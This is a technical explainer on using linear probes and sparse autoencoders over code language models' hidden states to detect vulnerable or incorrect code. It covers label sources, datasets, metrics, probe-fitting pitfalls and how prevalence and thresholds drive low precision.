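# Linear probes and sparse autoencoder features for reading classifier signals from code language models

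## The task: a yes/no answer from a code model's hidden states

To predict the next piece of text, a language model that processes source code computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a small classifier on these numbers to answer a yes/no question about the code, most often whether it contains a security flaw. The simplest such classifier, a linear probe, uses the numbers directly. A more elaborate method first converts them into a sparse set of learned features. *SAGE* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reported that a linear probe for vulnerabilities stalled at about 25% precision, meaning about three in four of its warnings were false, while the paper's sparse method passed 80% on the same data. It is not obvious from the two figures how much of that gap comes from the sparse features and how much from the data and the scoring.

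A C function that copies a user's name into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length is vulnerable. A 100-character name overwrites the memory next to the buffer, and an attacker may be able to use that to take control of the program. The task is to label this function vulnerable or safe using a hidden state from CodeLlama-7B, an open code model from Meta with seven billion parameters. The model serves only as a frozen backbone, which means it processes the function's text without any change to its parameters and doesn't generate an answer. A separate classifier predicts the label from one vector of a few thousand numbers, taken from partway through the model's computation.

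A tokenizer first cuts the function into tokens, which are short chunks such as a keyword, part of a variable name or a bracket. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, about thirty in a model of this size. Each layer updates every token's vector twice, first with an attention step that mixes in information from other tokens, then with a small network that transforms each vector separately. The vector for one token after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. A function of 471 tokens, the average in one of the datasets below, produces more than ten thousand hidden states.

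A classifier needs one vector, so researchers have to choose a layer and a pooling rule, which turns the many token vectors at that layer into one. Mean pooling averages them, maximum pooling keeps the largest value in each coordinate, and learned attention pooling trains a set of weights for a weighted average. The rule that needs the least computation keeps only the last token's hidden state. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole function. Shan and colleagues chose this rule for that reason, and because averaging might smooth away the trace of a single bad line. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, probed eight code models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters and found that changing only the pooling rule moved their main score by 0.117, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and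 a perfect classifier scores 1. Mean pooling gave their best score.

A linear probe is a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, that takes a frozen backbone's hidden states as input. It has one weight per coordinate. To score a hidden state h, it multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results with a constant: s = w·h + b. A logistic curve turns s into a number between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns that number into yes or no. The weight vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and s measures how far h lies along it. The probe cannot use two coordinates that matter only in combination. Researchers consider this limitation useful because the probe can succeed only if the backbone already separates the yes and no cases along some direction.

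A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that rebuilds a hidden state from a few active units. Its encoder maps the hidden state to a much wider layer, sixteen times as wide in SAGE, and sets most of that layer's units to zero. Each unit, called a latent or sparse feature, has its own direction in the space of hidden states, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary. The decoder rebuilds the state as the sum of zᵢdᵢ, where zᵢ is the activity of latent i and dᵢ is its direction (many versions add a constant vector). Researchers hope that each latent will respond to one recognisable thing, such as a missing length check, whereas a single coordinate of the raw hidden state mixes many things. An SAE probe is a simple classifier on the latents instead of on h. SAGE also uses the vulnerability label to train the SAE itself, which makes it a task-conditional SAE.

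### Where the labels come from

Labelling hundreds of thousands of functions by hand costs too much, so most vulnerable/safe labels come from version histories. Dataset builders go through public vulnerability records and collect the commits that fixed security flaws. For each commit, they label the old version of every changed function as vulnerable, and the new versions and all unchanged functions as safe.

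The rule is easy to apply but often wrong. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that a commit that fixes one function may also adjust its callers, add error messages elsewhere or change spacing, and the rule marks all of those functions as vulnerable. For BigVul, a widely used C/C++ dataset, they cite an earlier manual check in which only 25% of the sampled "vulnerable" functions deserved the label. They also had three annotators vote on 50 functions from each of several other datasets. The annotators judged the label correct for 24% of the functions sampled from CodeXGLUE and 94% of those from SVEN, a set of about 1,600 functions that experts had labelled by hand.

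PrimeVul uses stricter labelling rules. One labels a function vulnerable only if the security commit changed no other function, and 86% of those labels were found to be correct. The other labels a function vulnerable only if the public vulnerability record names it, or names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file, and 92% of those labels were found to be correct. So a high score on BigVul may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise functions that security commits change, which is a different and probably easier task than recognising vulnerable ones.

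Even when a function's label is correct, a classifier that sees only that function may not have enough information to determine it. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) cites a manual inspection in which Niklas Risse and colleagues found many functions that are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them.

The literature also uses labels for correctness and bug type. To label a program as correct or incorrect, researchers run it against unit tests, which feed it inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, and count it as correct if it passes them all. This label is based on the program's behaviour rather than a commit's history, but its accuracy depends on the tests. Bug-type labels come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue with numbered entries for kinds of flaw such as buffer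 overflows and injection attacks. Melo and colleagues train their bug-type classifiers only on vulnerable functions, so the classifiers predict the type of flaw, not whether a function is safe.

### The datasets

Shan and colleagues tested SAGE on their own refined versions of three datasets:

| Dataset | Languages | Training samples (vulnerable : safe) | Test samples (vulnerable : safe) | Mean length in tokens |
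|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | C/C++ | 16,296 (1:1) | 18,864 (1:17) | 471 |
| PrimeVul | C/C++ | 9,157 (1:1) | 24,788 (1:44) | 693 |
| PreciseBugs | 13 | 19,161 (1:4) | 2,775 (1:4) | 13,660 |

On the first two datasets, half of the training functions are vulnerable, but only one in 18 or one in 45 of the test functions is. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul's usual split were exact copies of training functions, so a classifier could get them right by memorizing. Shan and colleagues' refinement removes every training function whose similarity to some test function reaches 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes the test fairer but doesn't correct wrong labels.

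Ding and colleagues built the original PrimeVul dataset by merging BigVul with three similar collections, relabeling the result and removing duplicates, which left 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions. They used the oldest 80% of the data for training and the newest 10% for testing, because a detector in use would run on code written after its training.

PreciseBugs, a collection of bug fixes from open-source projects, is also split by date, with test samples from after January 2023. The samples are whole files, about 895 lines on average, and many are too long for the backbones. Shan and colleagues therefore cut a window of 4,096 tokens, centred where possible on the annotated bug or fix. A detector in real use has no such annotation, so the test is easier in this respect. Of the 13 languages, Kotlin and Swift have only six test samples each, and Objective-C has none.

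Each item in a paired dataset contains a function just before and just after a security fix, so the two versions share their author, their purpose and most of their text. PrimeVul includes 5,480 such pairs, with at least 80% of the text in common. Cichoń and Dmitruk pooled 5,705 C/C++ pairs from three sources, including 1,541 with flaws that someone had reproduced by running the code. Melo and colleagues used 1,618 C pairs from DeltaSecommits, 423 from SVEN and 4,101 from PreciseBugs. Shan and colleagues treat PreciseBugs as separate files rather than pairs.

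One way to score a pair is to count it as correct only if the classifier flags the old version and not the new one. Random guessing gets a quarter of pairs right and another quarter exactly backwards, so Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones. A looser test is ranking, which only requires the old version to score higher than the new one. Code length can distort both measures. In the pooled set, the repaired version is longer in 87.5% of pairs because fixes tend to add checks, so a rule that always picks the shorter version as vulnerable does very well using length alone. In DeltaSecommits, the vulnerable code is longer, by 20% on average.

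### The metrics, on one example

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, with these made-up results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Safe | 180 | 720 | 900 |

This is a confusion matrix. Prevalence, the share of functions that are vulnerable, is 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, 60 out of 240, or 25%. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that raise an alarm, 60%. The false positive rate is the share of safe functions that raise one, 180 out of 900, or 20%. Precision and the false positive rate both depend on the number of false alarms, but they have different denominators, so when few functions are vulnerable, a classifier can look good on one and poor on the other.

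Plain accuracy is 78% here, and a program that never raised an alarm would score 90%. Balanced accuracy avoids that trap by averaging recall (60%) with the share of safe functions correctly passed (80%), which gives 70%; the silent program gets 50%. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells and runs from -1 through 0, the level of guessing, to 1. Its numerator is the product of the two correct cells minus the product of the two wrong ones, and its denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

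MCC = (60 × 720 − 180 × 40) / √(240 × 760 × 100 × 900) ≈ 0.28

Many papers also give F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.35 in this example. An F1 measured on one dataset may not hold on another. Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2, a 7B code model, on BigVul and measured an F1 of 68% on BigVul's test set but 3% on PrimeVul's. Training on PrimeVul raised the PrimeVul score only to 18%. They prefer to cap the false positive rate at 0.5% and report the share of vulnerable functions that the detector then misses. CodeBERT, a smaller model, had an F1 of 63% on BigVul but missed 82% of vulnerable functions under that cap.

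Moving the threshold changes all of these numbers but not AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. AUROC is the chance that a random vulnerable function scores above a random safe one. The example contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such combinations, and if the vulnerable function scores higher in 70,200 of them, AUROC is 0.78. Ranking within pairs is a different test, since it compares each vulnerable function only with its own repaired version. D-prime is the distance between the two classes' mean scores divided by their common standard deviation. With a mean of 2.1 for vulnerable functions, 1.0 for safe ones and a standard deviation of 1.0 in both classes, d-prime is 1.1. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.78.

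### Why read hidden states when agents already find flaws

AI systems now find serious vulnerabilities without linear probes or sparse autoencoders. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a language behind nearly 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reported that either could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces one flaw to a 2024 audit, after which PHP's security team argued over a fix for months, with no known way to exploit the flaw. The 2026 reports made its full impact clear. Two weeks after the PHP release, OpenAI's *A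 thousand fewer paths to root* described an agent pipeline that, in one run, validated and generated patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, at an API cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

A classifier on hidden states gives only a score, with no explanation or patch, but it needs just one pass through the backbone and generates no text. Shan and colleagues report training SAGE on a 7B backbone in 2.6 hours on consumer graphics cards. That could make it practical to score every function in a large project and send the highest-scoring ones to a method that needs more compute. A classifier can also provide evidence about what a model represents, which the model's written answers may not reveal. When Cichoń and Dmitruk asked six open models for verdicts on 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, the answers ranked the vulnerable version higher in 50% to 57% of pairs, with ties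 counted as coin flips. Linear probes on the hidden states of 67 models, including those six, ranked a median of 78% correctly even among pairs of nearly equal length, against 64% for a baseline that only weighs which code tokens occur. But the probes' median fell to 55% on the 125 pairs where the fix had removed code, so much of what they detect is the kind of code that fixes add.

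## Fitting a linear probe, and what it recovers from code models

To fit a linear probe, researchers store a model's hidden states for labelled functions, choose a layer and a pooling rule, rescale the vectors, fit a logistic regression and set a threshold. They then test the probe on functions they didn't use in any of those steps. Fitting the regression takes seconds. Most mistakes happen in the other steps, and they usually make a probe look better than it is.

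Researchers split the data into three sets. They fit the probe's weights on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as the layer, and use the test set only once, for the final score. When data are scarce, cross-validation replaces the first two sets. Researchers split the data outside the test set into, say, five folds, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until they have scored every fold.

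### Storing the hidden states

Because the backbone is frozen, it has to process each function only once, and later experiments can reuse the saved states. CodeLlama-7B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. For 10,000 functions, one pooled vector per layer takes about 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Saving the states for every token would take about 1.2 terabytes for functions as long as BigVul's, so it helps to choose a few pooling rules before running the backbone.

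Text placed before the function also changes its hidden states, because each token's state depends on all the tokens before it. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) put two vulnerable and two safe examples before the code being classified. For a 7B model, this raised their probe's accuracy from 68% to 76–79%, depending on the probe version.

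### Choosing the layer and the pooling rule

The usual way to choose a layer is to fit one probe per layer and keep the one with the best validation score. Choosing by test score inflates the result, because with thirty layers to pick from, one will probably do well on that test set by luck. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, where the task is to pick the one correct program out of four candidates for a programming problem. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems whose solutions call external libraries, accuracy averaged 56.7% when the layer was chosen by validation score and 61.6% when it was chosen by test score.

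Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, avoids the problem with nested cross-validation. A random 20% of the data is set aside for testing, and five-fold cross-validation on the other 80% picks the layer and the strength of the penalty described below. The probe is then refitted on the full 80% and scored once on the 20%. The whole procedure is repeated 50 times with new random splits. The choice of layer hardly mattered here, since the eight layers tried (29 to 36 of 36) had cross-validation AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.878.

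Even when probe settings are chosen properly, their score on the data used to choose them overestimates how well they will do on new data. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, searched over layers, pooling rules and penalties for five models. The best settings had cross-validation AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85, but on 152 held-out functions two of the five fell to 0.77 and 0.79. Some of that drop may be chance, since the test set is small.

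The evidence doesn't settle which pooling rule is best. Maximum pooling can preserve a strong response to one bad line. Either maximum pooling or a variant that works on windows of 16 tokens did best for all five of Wiryadi's models, whereas the mean did best for Melo and colleagues. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the better rule depended on the benchmark. With the same method and prompt, averaging gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench across four models, against 48% to 54% for the last token. On HumanEval, a set of 164 simpler Python problems, the last token gave 65% to 75% and averaging gave 50% to 64%. A researcher who fixes the rule in advance may therefore mistake a poor choice of pooling for a missing signal, so the rule is better chosen using validation data, along with other settings.

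### Scaling and fitting

Standardising means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training set only. Some coordinates of a hidden state vary much more than others, so without standardising, the penalty would fall hardest on those that vary least, because they need large weights to have any effect.

The logistic model then gives the probability that a function with hidden state h is vulnerable:

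p = σ(w·h + b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise a loss over the N training functions, where yᵢ is 1 for a vulnerable function and 0 for a safe one:

L(w, b) = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

The sum penalises confident errors. A vulnerable function with p = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to it, and one with p = 0.1 adds about 2.3. The last term, L2 regularisation, is the squared length of the weight vector multiplied by a constant α. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the same loss to probe for grammatical sentences and, as is usual, tunes α on development data.

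The penalty matters because hidden states have so many coordinates. Di Cicco fits each probe on about 355 examples with 2,560 coordinates each. With more coordinates than examples, some weight vector will almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect training accuracy with a poor validation score is the sign that the penalty is too weak. In many programs, the user sets the penalty through a parameter C, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Di Cicco's most frequent choice and all five of Wiryadi's were the smallest C tried, so an even stronger penalty might have worked better.

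Some researchers also use principal component analysis (PCA) to shorten the vectors before fitting the probe, keeping only the directions along which the data vary most. Di Cicco keeps enough directions to cover 95% of the variance. PCA makes overfitting less likely, but it loses any signal that lies along a direction with little variance.

### The difference of class means

A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the mean hidden state of the safe functions from that of the vulnerable ones: d = μ₁ − μ₀. A new function's score is the projection of its hidden state on d. Only the layer and pooling rule need tuning, and d is hard to overfit.

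The difference of means ignores how the coordinates vary together. Suppose coordinate 1 is the sum of a vulnerability signal, 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe, and a number that reflects the function's length. Coordinate 2 contains only the length number. If length is unrelated to the label, the class means differ by (1, 0). The difference of means therefore uses only coordinate 1, and its scores vary with length as well as vulnerability. Logistic regression can learn weights proportional to (1, −1), which cancel the length. More generally, if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear direction is Σ⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the class means. Logistic regression approaches this direction given enough data. With few examples, though, it may learn corrections that fit only noise, and the difference of means can then do better.

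Ribeiro and colleagues compared the difference of means with PCA applied to the differences between correct and incorrect programs. The difference of means was generally better on both benchmarks, and no other setting's advantage held on both. They did not test logistic regression. Yu and colleagues compared a difference of means with the weight vector of a logistic-style probe by adding each to a model's hidden states while it wrote code. For a 7B model, the share of outputs that a static analyser passed as secure rose from 76.8% to 84.0% with the difference of means and 84.3% with the probe's weights. These similar gains suggest that both directions capture something the model uses, but they don't show which one classifies better.

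### Setting the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 is reasonable when half the functions are vulnerable and the probabilities are accurate. Otherwise, researchers should choose the threshold on the validation set. *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* (Huang and Nishikino, 2025) uses the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. J is 0.40 for the example classifier in the confusion matrix above. The paper sets the threshold on the training data, which is risky because a probe separates the functions it was fitted on better than new ones. If the threshold is wrong, the recall or false positive rate on the test set will be far from what the researcher aimed for. J also doesn't depend on how rare vulnerable functions are, so when they are rare, the threshold that maximises it can produce mostly false alarms. Many probing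 studies report only AUROC and never set a threshold.

### Leaks and shortcuts

A test set leaks when a probe could have memorised some of the answers during training, as with the duplicated functions in BigVul. Removing copies and near-copies helps, but functions from one project also share helper code, naming habits and types of bug. Wiryadi therefore assigned every project entirely to training or to evaluation, and grouped the cross-validation folds by project too. A large drop in the score after this regrouping suggests that the earlier score came partly from leakage. Grouping by project also makes the estimate noisier, because there are fewer projects than functions.

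A buggy function and its patched copy cause a different problem, because they have nearly the same text but opposite labels. If the buggy version is in the training set and the patched one is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the buggy version will tend to classify the patched one as vulnerable too. This can lower the score, even below chance. Melo and colleagues prevent this by keeping both versions of a function in the same fold.

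Splitting the data correctly doesn't remove shortcuts, which are properties that correlate with the label in both training and test data. Code length is the obvious one, since security fixes tend to add code. The first check is to fit a classifier on length alone. If it scores close to the probe, the probe's score is little evidence of anything beyond length.

Di Cicco also removes length from the hidden states. A linear regression on the training data estimates how each coordinate hⱼ changes with the number of tokens n, as hⱼ ≈ aⱼ + cⱼn. Subtracting that estimate leaves only the part of hⱼ that length doesn't linearly explain. After this subtraction, the AUROC of the probe, which predicts whether a model's code will be correct, fell from 0.881 to 0.842. Length alone gave 0.657, and three non-linear models fitted on length did no better, so length explains little of the probe's result. The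 subtraction can still leave behind curved effects of length and any shortcut that nobody thought to measure.

### Whether code is correct

Di Cicco's probe makes its prediction before the model writes any code, using only the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The model was Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and its first attempt passed the unit tests on 40.1% of 444 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881.

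The problems ranged from easy to hard, and each appears only once in the data, so the probe may have learned to recognise which problems are hard for this model. That is useful, but different from recognising a bug. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) also suggests this. Its probes are non-linear and read hidden states from code generation, yet their best AUROC on LiveCodeBench was 0.90, hardly above what Di Cicco got from the prompt alone. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and selections of problems.

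Ribeiro and colleagues' task rules out this explanation because all four candidate programs answer the same problem. Guessing would pick the correct one 25% of the time, and their better settings reached 65% to 77%, so the hidden states contain something that distinguishes one solution from another. This may not be correctness alone, because the correct program in each fitting pair is the benchmark's reference solution, while the incorrect one comes from a language model. A direction could therefore partly separate the two writing styles. Directions also transferred unevenly. When the researchers fitted them on MBPP+, another set of Python problems, average accuracy across all settings fell from 52% to 35% on BigCodeBench and from 50% to 43% on HumanEval.

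To isolate the bug itself, they introduced single faults into the reference solutions, such as replacing `a + b` with `a - b` or deleting a statement, and kept the altered programs that failed the tests. Directions fitted on these pairs scored 83.3% on held-out BigCodeBench pairs of the same kind. When the same directions were used to pick the correct program from BigCodeBench's four candidates, they scored 19.6%, worse than guessing. Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench raised this only to 32.9%. The loss was much smaller on HumanEval, where the single-fault directions scored 47.6% and directions fitted on the original pairs scored 52.8%. A probe can therefore separate correct code from altered code well and still be of little use on the mistakes that models make.

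Finding the faulty line is harder still. Klassert's best setting placed a faulty line among its top three in 81% of programs already known to be wrong, but predictions were much weaker when correct and incorrect programs were mixed. Huang and Nishikino trained a small neural network on hidden states from 368 Python tasks and applied it to other tasks. On Java repairs written by a 32B model, the network's top-ranked line contained 12% of the faulty tokens on average, compared with 25% for a ranking that used only the model's output probabilities and needed no training. On translation between Python and Java, the network did slightly better, at 5% compared with 3%.

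### Whether code is secure

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, also read the prompt's last token, but to predict whether the model's code would be both functional and secure. They made small random changes to the prompts of a security benchmark and tested the resulting code for both properties. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made a 33B model leave out the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its target folder.

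A separate probe was fitted for each combination of model, programming language and bug type, using mutated versions of the prompt. Logistic regression worked better than a small neural network for two of the three models, and worse for the third. The mean AUROC on held-out mutations was about 0.70 for every model. Probes for flaws in input handling, such as command injection (0.830) and SQL injection (0.780), averaged 0.753. Probes for flaws that depend on one unsafe setting, such as weak cryptography with the signature algorithm DSA (0.584), averaged 0.674.

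The researchers suggest that a model plans an extra check before it starts writing, because the check changes the structure of the function, but picks an algorithm name or key size only when it reaches that point. If so, a probe that reads hidden states during generation should find the missing signal. They propose this test but did not run it. They also chose the two groups by hand, apparently after seeing the scores, so the gap needs to be confirmed on new bug types. The train/test split makes the task easier for the probes, because each prompt token has 18 mutations and a random split puts some of them in training and others in the test set. A probe could therefore score well by learning which prompt positions are sensitive, without learning anything general about security.

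Yu and colleagues tested probes on existing code, using nine bug types from SVEN with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions. Asking the models directly gave accuracies of 40% to 51%, no better than guessing. Linear probes on the same models reached 69% to 72% for the 3B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, 76% to 79% for the 7B and 78% to 82% for the 14B. The two ends of each range are the results for a probe on the full hidden state and a probe after PCA, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which is which. Small neural networks were no better, at 72%, 77% and 80% respectively.

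The differences between bug types were larger. In the 14B model, accuracy averaged 88% or 93%, depending on the version of the probe, for four mostly Python types: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. For five mostly C types it averaged 70% or 74%, and out-of-bounds reads and null pointer errors reached only 60%. The 7B model showed a similar gap, but the 3B model showed almost none. Accuracy for each type moves in steps of ten points, which suggests about ten test snippets per type, so one snippet could change a type's ranking. The researchers describe a random split within each type and don't mention keeping pairs together.

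Wiryadi trained probes on the same four Python bug types with stricter splits. They reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85 on held-out projects, which shows that the signal carries over to new projects. The signal was much weaker on new bug types. On 147 real vulnerabilities of types absent from training, each fixed by changing a single function, the probes ranked the vulnerable version above its fix 61% to 67% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models' written answers were of little help, since they gave both versions the same verdict in 72% to 97% of pairs. The models' internal yes/no probabilities after step-by-step reasoning came closer to the probes at this ranking, and the probes' advantage was statistically significant in only one of the five models. In preliminary runs on C and C++ bug types, the probes scored at chance. Wiryadi leaves open whether the language, the bug types or the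 small sample was responsible.

### What is easy to read and what is not

Probes do best on properties that show in the general character of a text. The topic and difficulty of a programming problem are visible in its wording, which may be why the prompt alone predicts success so well. Bug types differ in the kind of code they occur in, and Melo and colleagues' probes distinguished two types with a median AUROC of 0.877, compared with at best 0.648 for vulnerable and safe C code. Structural complexity also seems to be available in early layers. In *LPASS*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict two measures of code complexity, and used them to decide how many layers a vulnerability detector needs. They could remove 13 of the 18 layers of Gemma, a 2B model, before fine-tuning it, with little or no loss of accuracy. Their "linear probes" are small neural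 networks, so this doesn't show that complexity is linearly readable.

Probes detect security flaws more easily when the flaws take a recognisable form. Vulnerable SQL code often joins user input to a query with string operations, and the fix replaces these with a standard call that looks much the same across projects. Single faults introduced by a fixed set of rules may be easy to detect for a similar reason. Out-of-bounds reads have no standard form, because an expression such as `buffer[i]` occurs in both safe and vulnerable functions. Whether it is safe depends on how large `i` can become and how long the buffer is. The low scores for C memory errors and for bug types missing from training fit this explanation, although the test sets are small.

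## How base rates and thresholds produce low precision

A linear probe's precision depends on how rare vulnerable functions are in the test set, where the threshold sits and how many labels are wrong, as well as on how well the probe separates vulnerable functions from the rest. A probe that ranks functions well can therefore still have a precision of 25%. The linear probe's precision of about 25% on BigVul doesn't by itself support Shan and colleagues' interpretation that the vulnerability signal is entangled, meaning that it overlaps so much with other content in the hidden state that a linear classifier can't separate it.

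### Precision depends on prevalence

Suppose a test set has n functions and prevalence p. The probe raises recall × n × p correct alarms on the vulnerable functions and FPR × n × (1 − p) false alarms on the safe ones, where FPR is the false positive rate. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives precision, and n cancels:

precision = recall × p / (recall × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Recall is computed only from the positives and FPR only from the negatives, so adding more safe functions of the same kind to the test set changes neither. It does add false alarms, which lowers precision. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, checked the formula on simulated data. He measured a logistic regression on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then predicted its precision on a test set with only 500 positives. The predictions closely matched the measured values.

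Shan and colleagues report recall and balanced accuracy for their probes. Because balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and 1 − FPR, FPR = 1 + recall − 2 × balanced accuracy. For the CodeLlama-7B probe on BigVul, recall is 76.87% and balanced accuracy 81.71%, which gives an FPR of 13.45%. With 17 safe functions for every vulnerable one:

precision = 0.7687 / (0.7687 + 17 × 0.1345) ≈ 0.25

Among 100 vulnerable and 1,700 safe functions, the probe flags 77 vulnerable ones and 229 safe ones. If there were only 100 safe functions, it would flag about 13 of them, and its precision would be 85%.

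On PrimeVul, the same kind of probe has a recall of 69.76% and a balanced accuracy of 72.67%, so its FPR is 24.4%. With 44 safe functions for every vulnerable one, its precision is 6%. The table shows both probes' precision at other ratios, assuming their recall and FPR stay the same.

| Vulnerable : safe | Precision with the BigVul probe's recall and FPR | Precision with the PrimeVul probe's recall and FPR |
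|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 85% | 74% |
| 1:4 | 59% | 42% |
| 1:17 | **25%** (BigVul test set) | 14% |
| 1:44 | 11% | **6%** (PrimeVul test set) |

The rarer positives in PrimeVul alone would therefore lower precision from 25% on BigVul to 11%. The rest of the drop, to 6%, comes from a probe that separates the classes less well.

A classifier that flags functions at random has a precision equal to the prevalence, so a probe's precision is best compared with prevalence. The BigVul probe's precision of 25% is about four and a half times the prevalence of 5.6%, and the PrimeVul probe's 6% is nearly three times the prevalence of 2.2%. The CodeLlama probe's precision on PreciseBugs is higher than the PrimeVul probe's, at 15%, but it is no better than flagging at random because about a fifth of the PreciseBugs test samples are vulnerable.

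Prevalence varies just as widely across commonly used datasets. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) lists 45.5% vulnerable samples for CVEfixes, 5.7% for DiverseVul and 2.9% for PrimeVul. With the BigVul probe's recall and FPR, precision would be 83% on CVEfixes, 26% on DiverseVul and 15% on PrimeVul.

Prevalence can change which of two classifiers looks better. Suppose classifier A has a recall of 80% and an FPR of 10%, and classifier B has a recall of 50% and an FPR of 1%. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, A has the higher F1, 0.84 against 0.66. With 17 negatives per positive, B's is higher, 0.60 against 0.46. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) warns that this allows researchers to pick a ratio that favors their method. It recommends measuring recall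 and FPR on as much data as possible and computing precision for a range of prevalences, rather than discarding test data to imitate one ratio.

### Why the default threshold is in the wrong place

Shan and colleagues trained on BigVul at 1:1 and tested at 1:17. To see what this does to a logistic regression, it helps to write its score as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "vulnerable" divided by the probability of "safe". Williams splits the log-odds into two terms:

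log-odds = log (density of h among vulnerable functions / density of h among safe functions) + log (vulnerable / safe in the training set)

The first term compares how typical the hidden state h is of each class. The second is a constant, which is zero when the ratio of vulnerable to non-vulnerable functions is 1:1. A threshold of 0.5 then flags every function whose hidden state is even slightly more typical of vulnerable code. At 1:17, a function with the same score of exactly 0.5 has only a 1 in 18 chance of being vulnerable.

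The correction replaces the training ratio with the ratio expected in use:

b_new = b + log (vulnerable / safe in use) − log (vulnerable / safe in training)

For a probe trained at 1:1, correcting for the base rate subtracts ln 17 ≈ 2.83 from the intercept b on BigVul and ln 44 ≈ 3.78 on PrimeVul. If the uncorrected probe gives a function a 90% chance of being vulnerable, the odds are 9 to 1. The correction divides these odds by 17 on BigVul, which lowers the probability to 35%, and by 44 on PrimeVul, which lowers it to 17%. Keeping the old intercept and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 17/18 (0.944) on BigVul or 44/45 (0.978) on PrimeVul flags the same functions as correcting the intercept and leaving the threshold at 0.5.

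A threshold of 0.5 on the corrected scale minimises the total number of errors, so it is the best choice if a missed vulnerability is as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 17 times as bad, the best threshold is a corrected probability of 1/18, which at a class ratio of 1:17 is equivalent to the threshold the uncorrected probe already uses. Low precision may then be acceptable in exchange for high recall.

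The correction doesn't change the weights w, so the functions stay in the same order and AUROC stays the same. Rebalancing the training data also does little to improve the order. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) rebalanced ten clinical datasets to 1:1 in three ways and retrained models on them. AUROC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, and the predicted probabilities became less accurate.

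The formula assumes that rebalancing changed only the class proportions, which is true when safe functions are dropped at random. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the correction doesn't apply to SMOTE, which creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones and so also changes what the positives look like. Subtracting a constant also isn't enough for an overfitted probe, because its scores are too extreme. In both cases, a researcher can use Platt scaling, which fits a new logistic curve from scores to labels on held-out data with the right prevalence. In Liu's tests on tree-based classifiers, Platt scaling cut the average calibration error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021.

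### What a precision-recall curve adds

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every possible threshold. Shan and colleagues give one operating point per probe, with no curve or AUROC, so the rest of the curve has to be estimated. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, one point is enough to determine it. For the CodeLlama probe on BigVul, this assumption gives an AUROC of about 0.90 and the following points:

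| Threshold | Recall | FPR | Precision at 1:17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 77% | 13.5% | 25% |
| Higher | 50% | 3.3% | 47% |
| Corrected for prevalence | 27% | 0.7% | 69% |
| Higher still | 16% | 0.2% | 80% |

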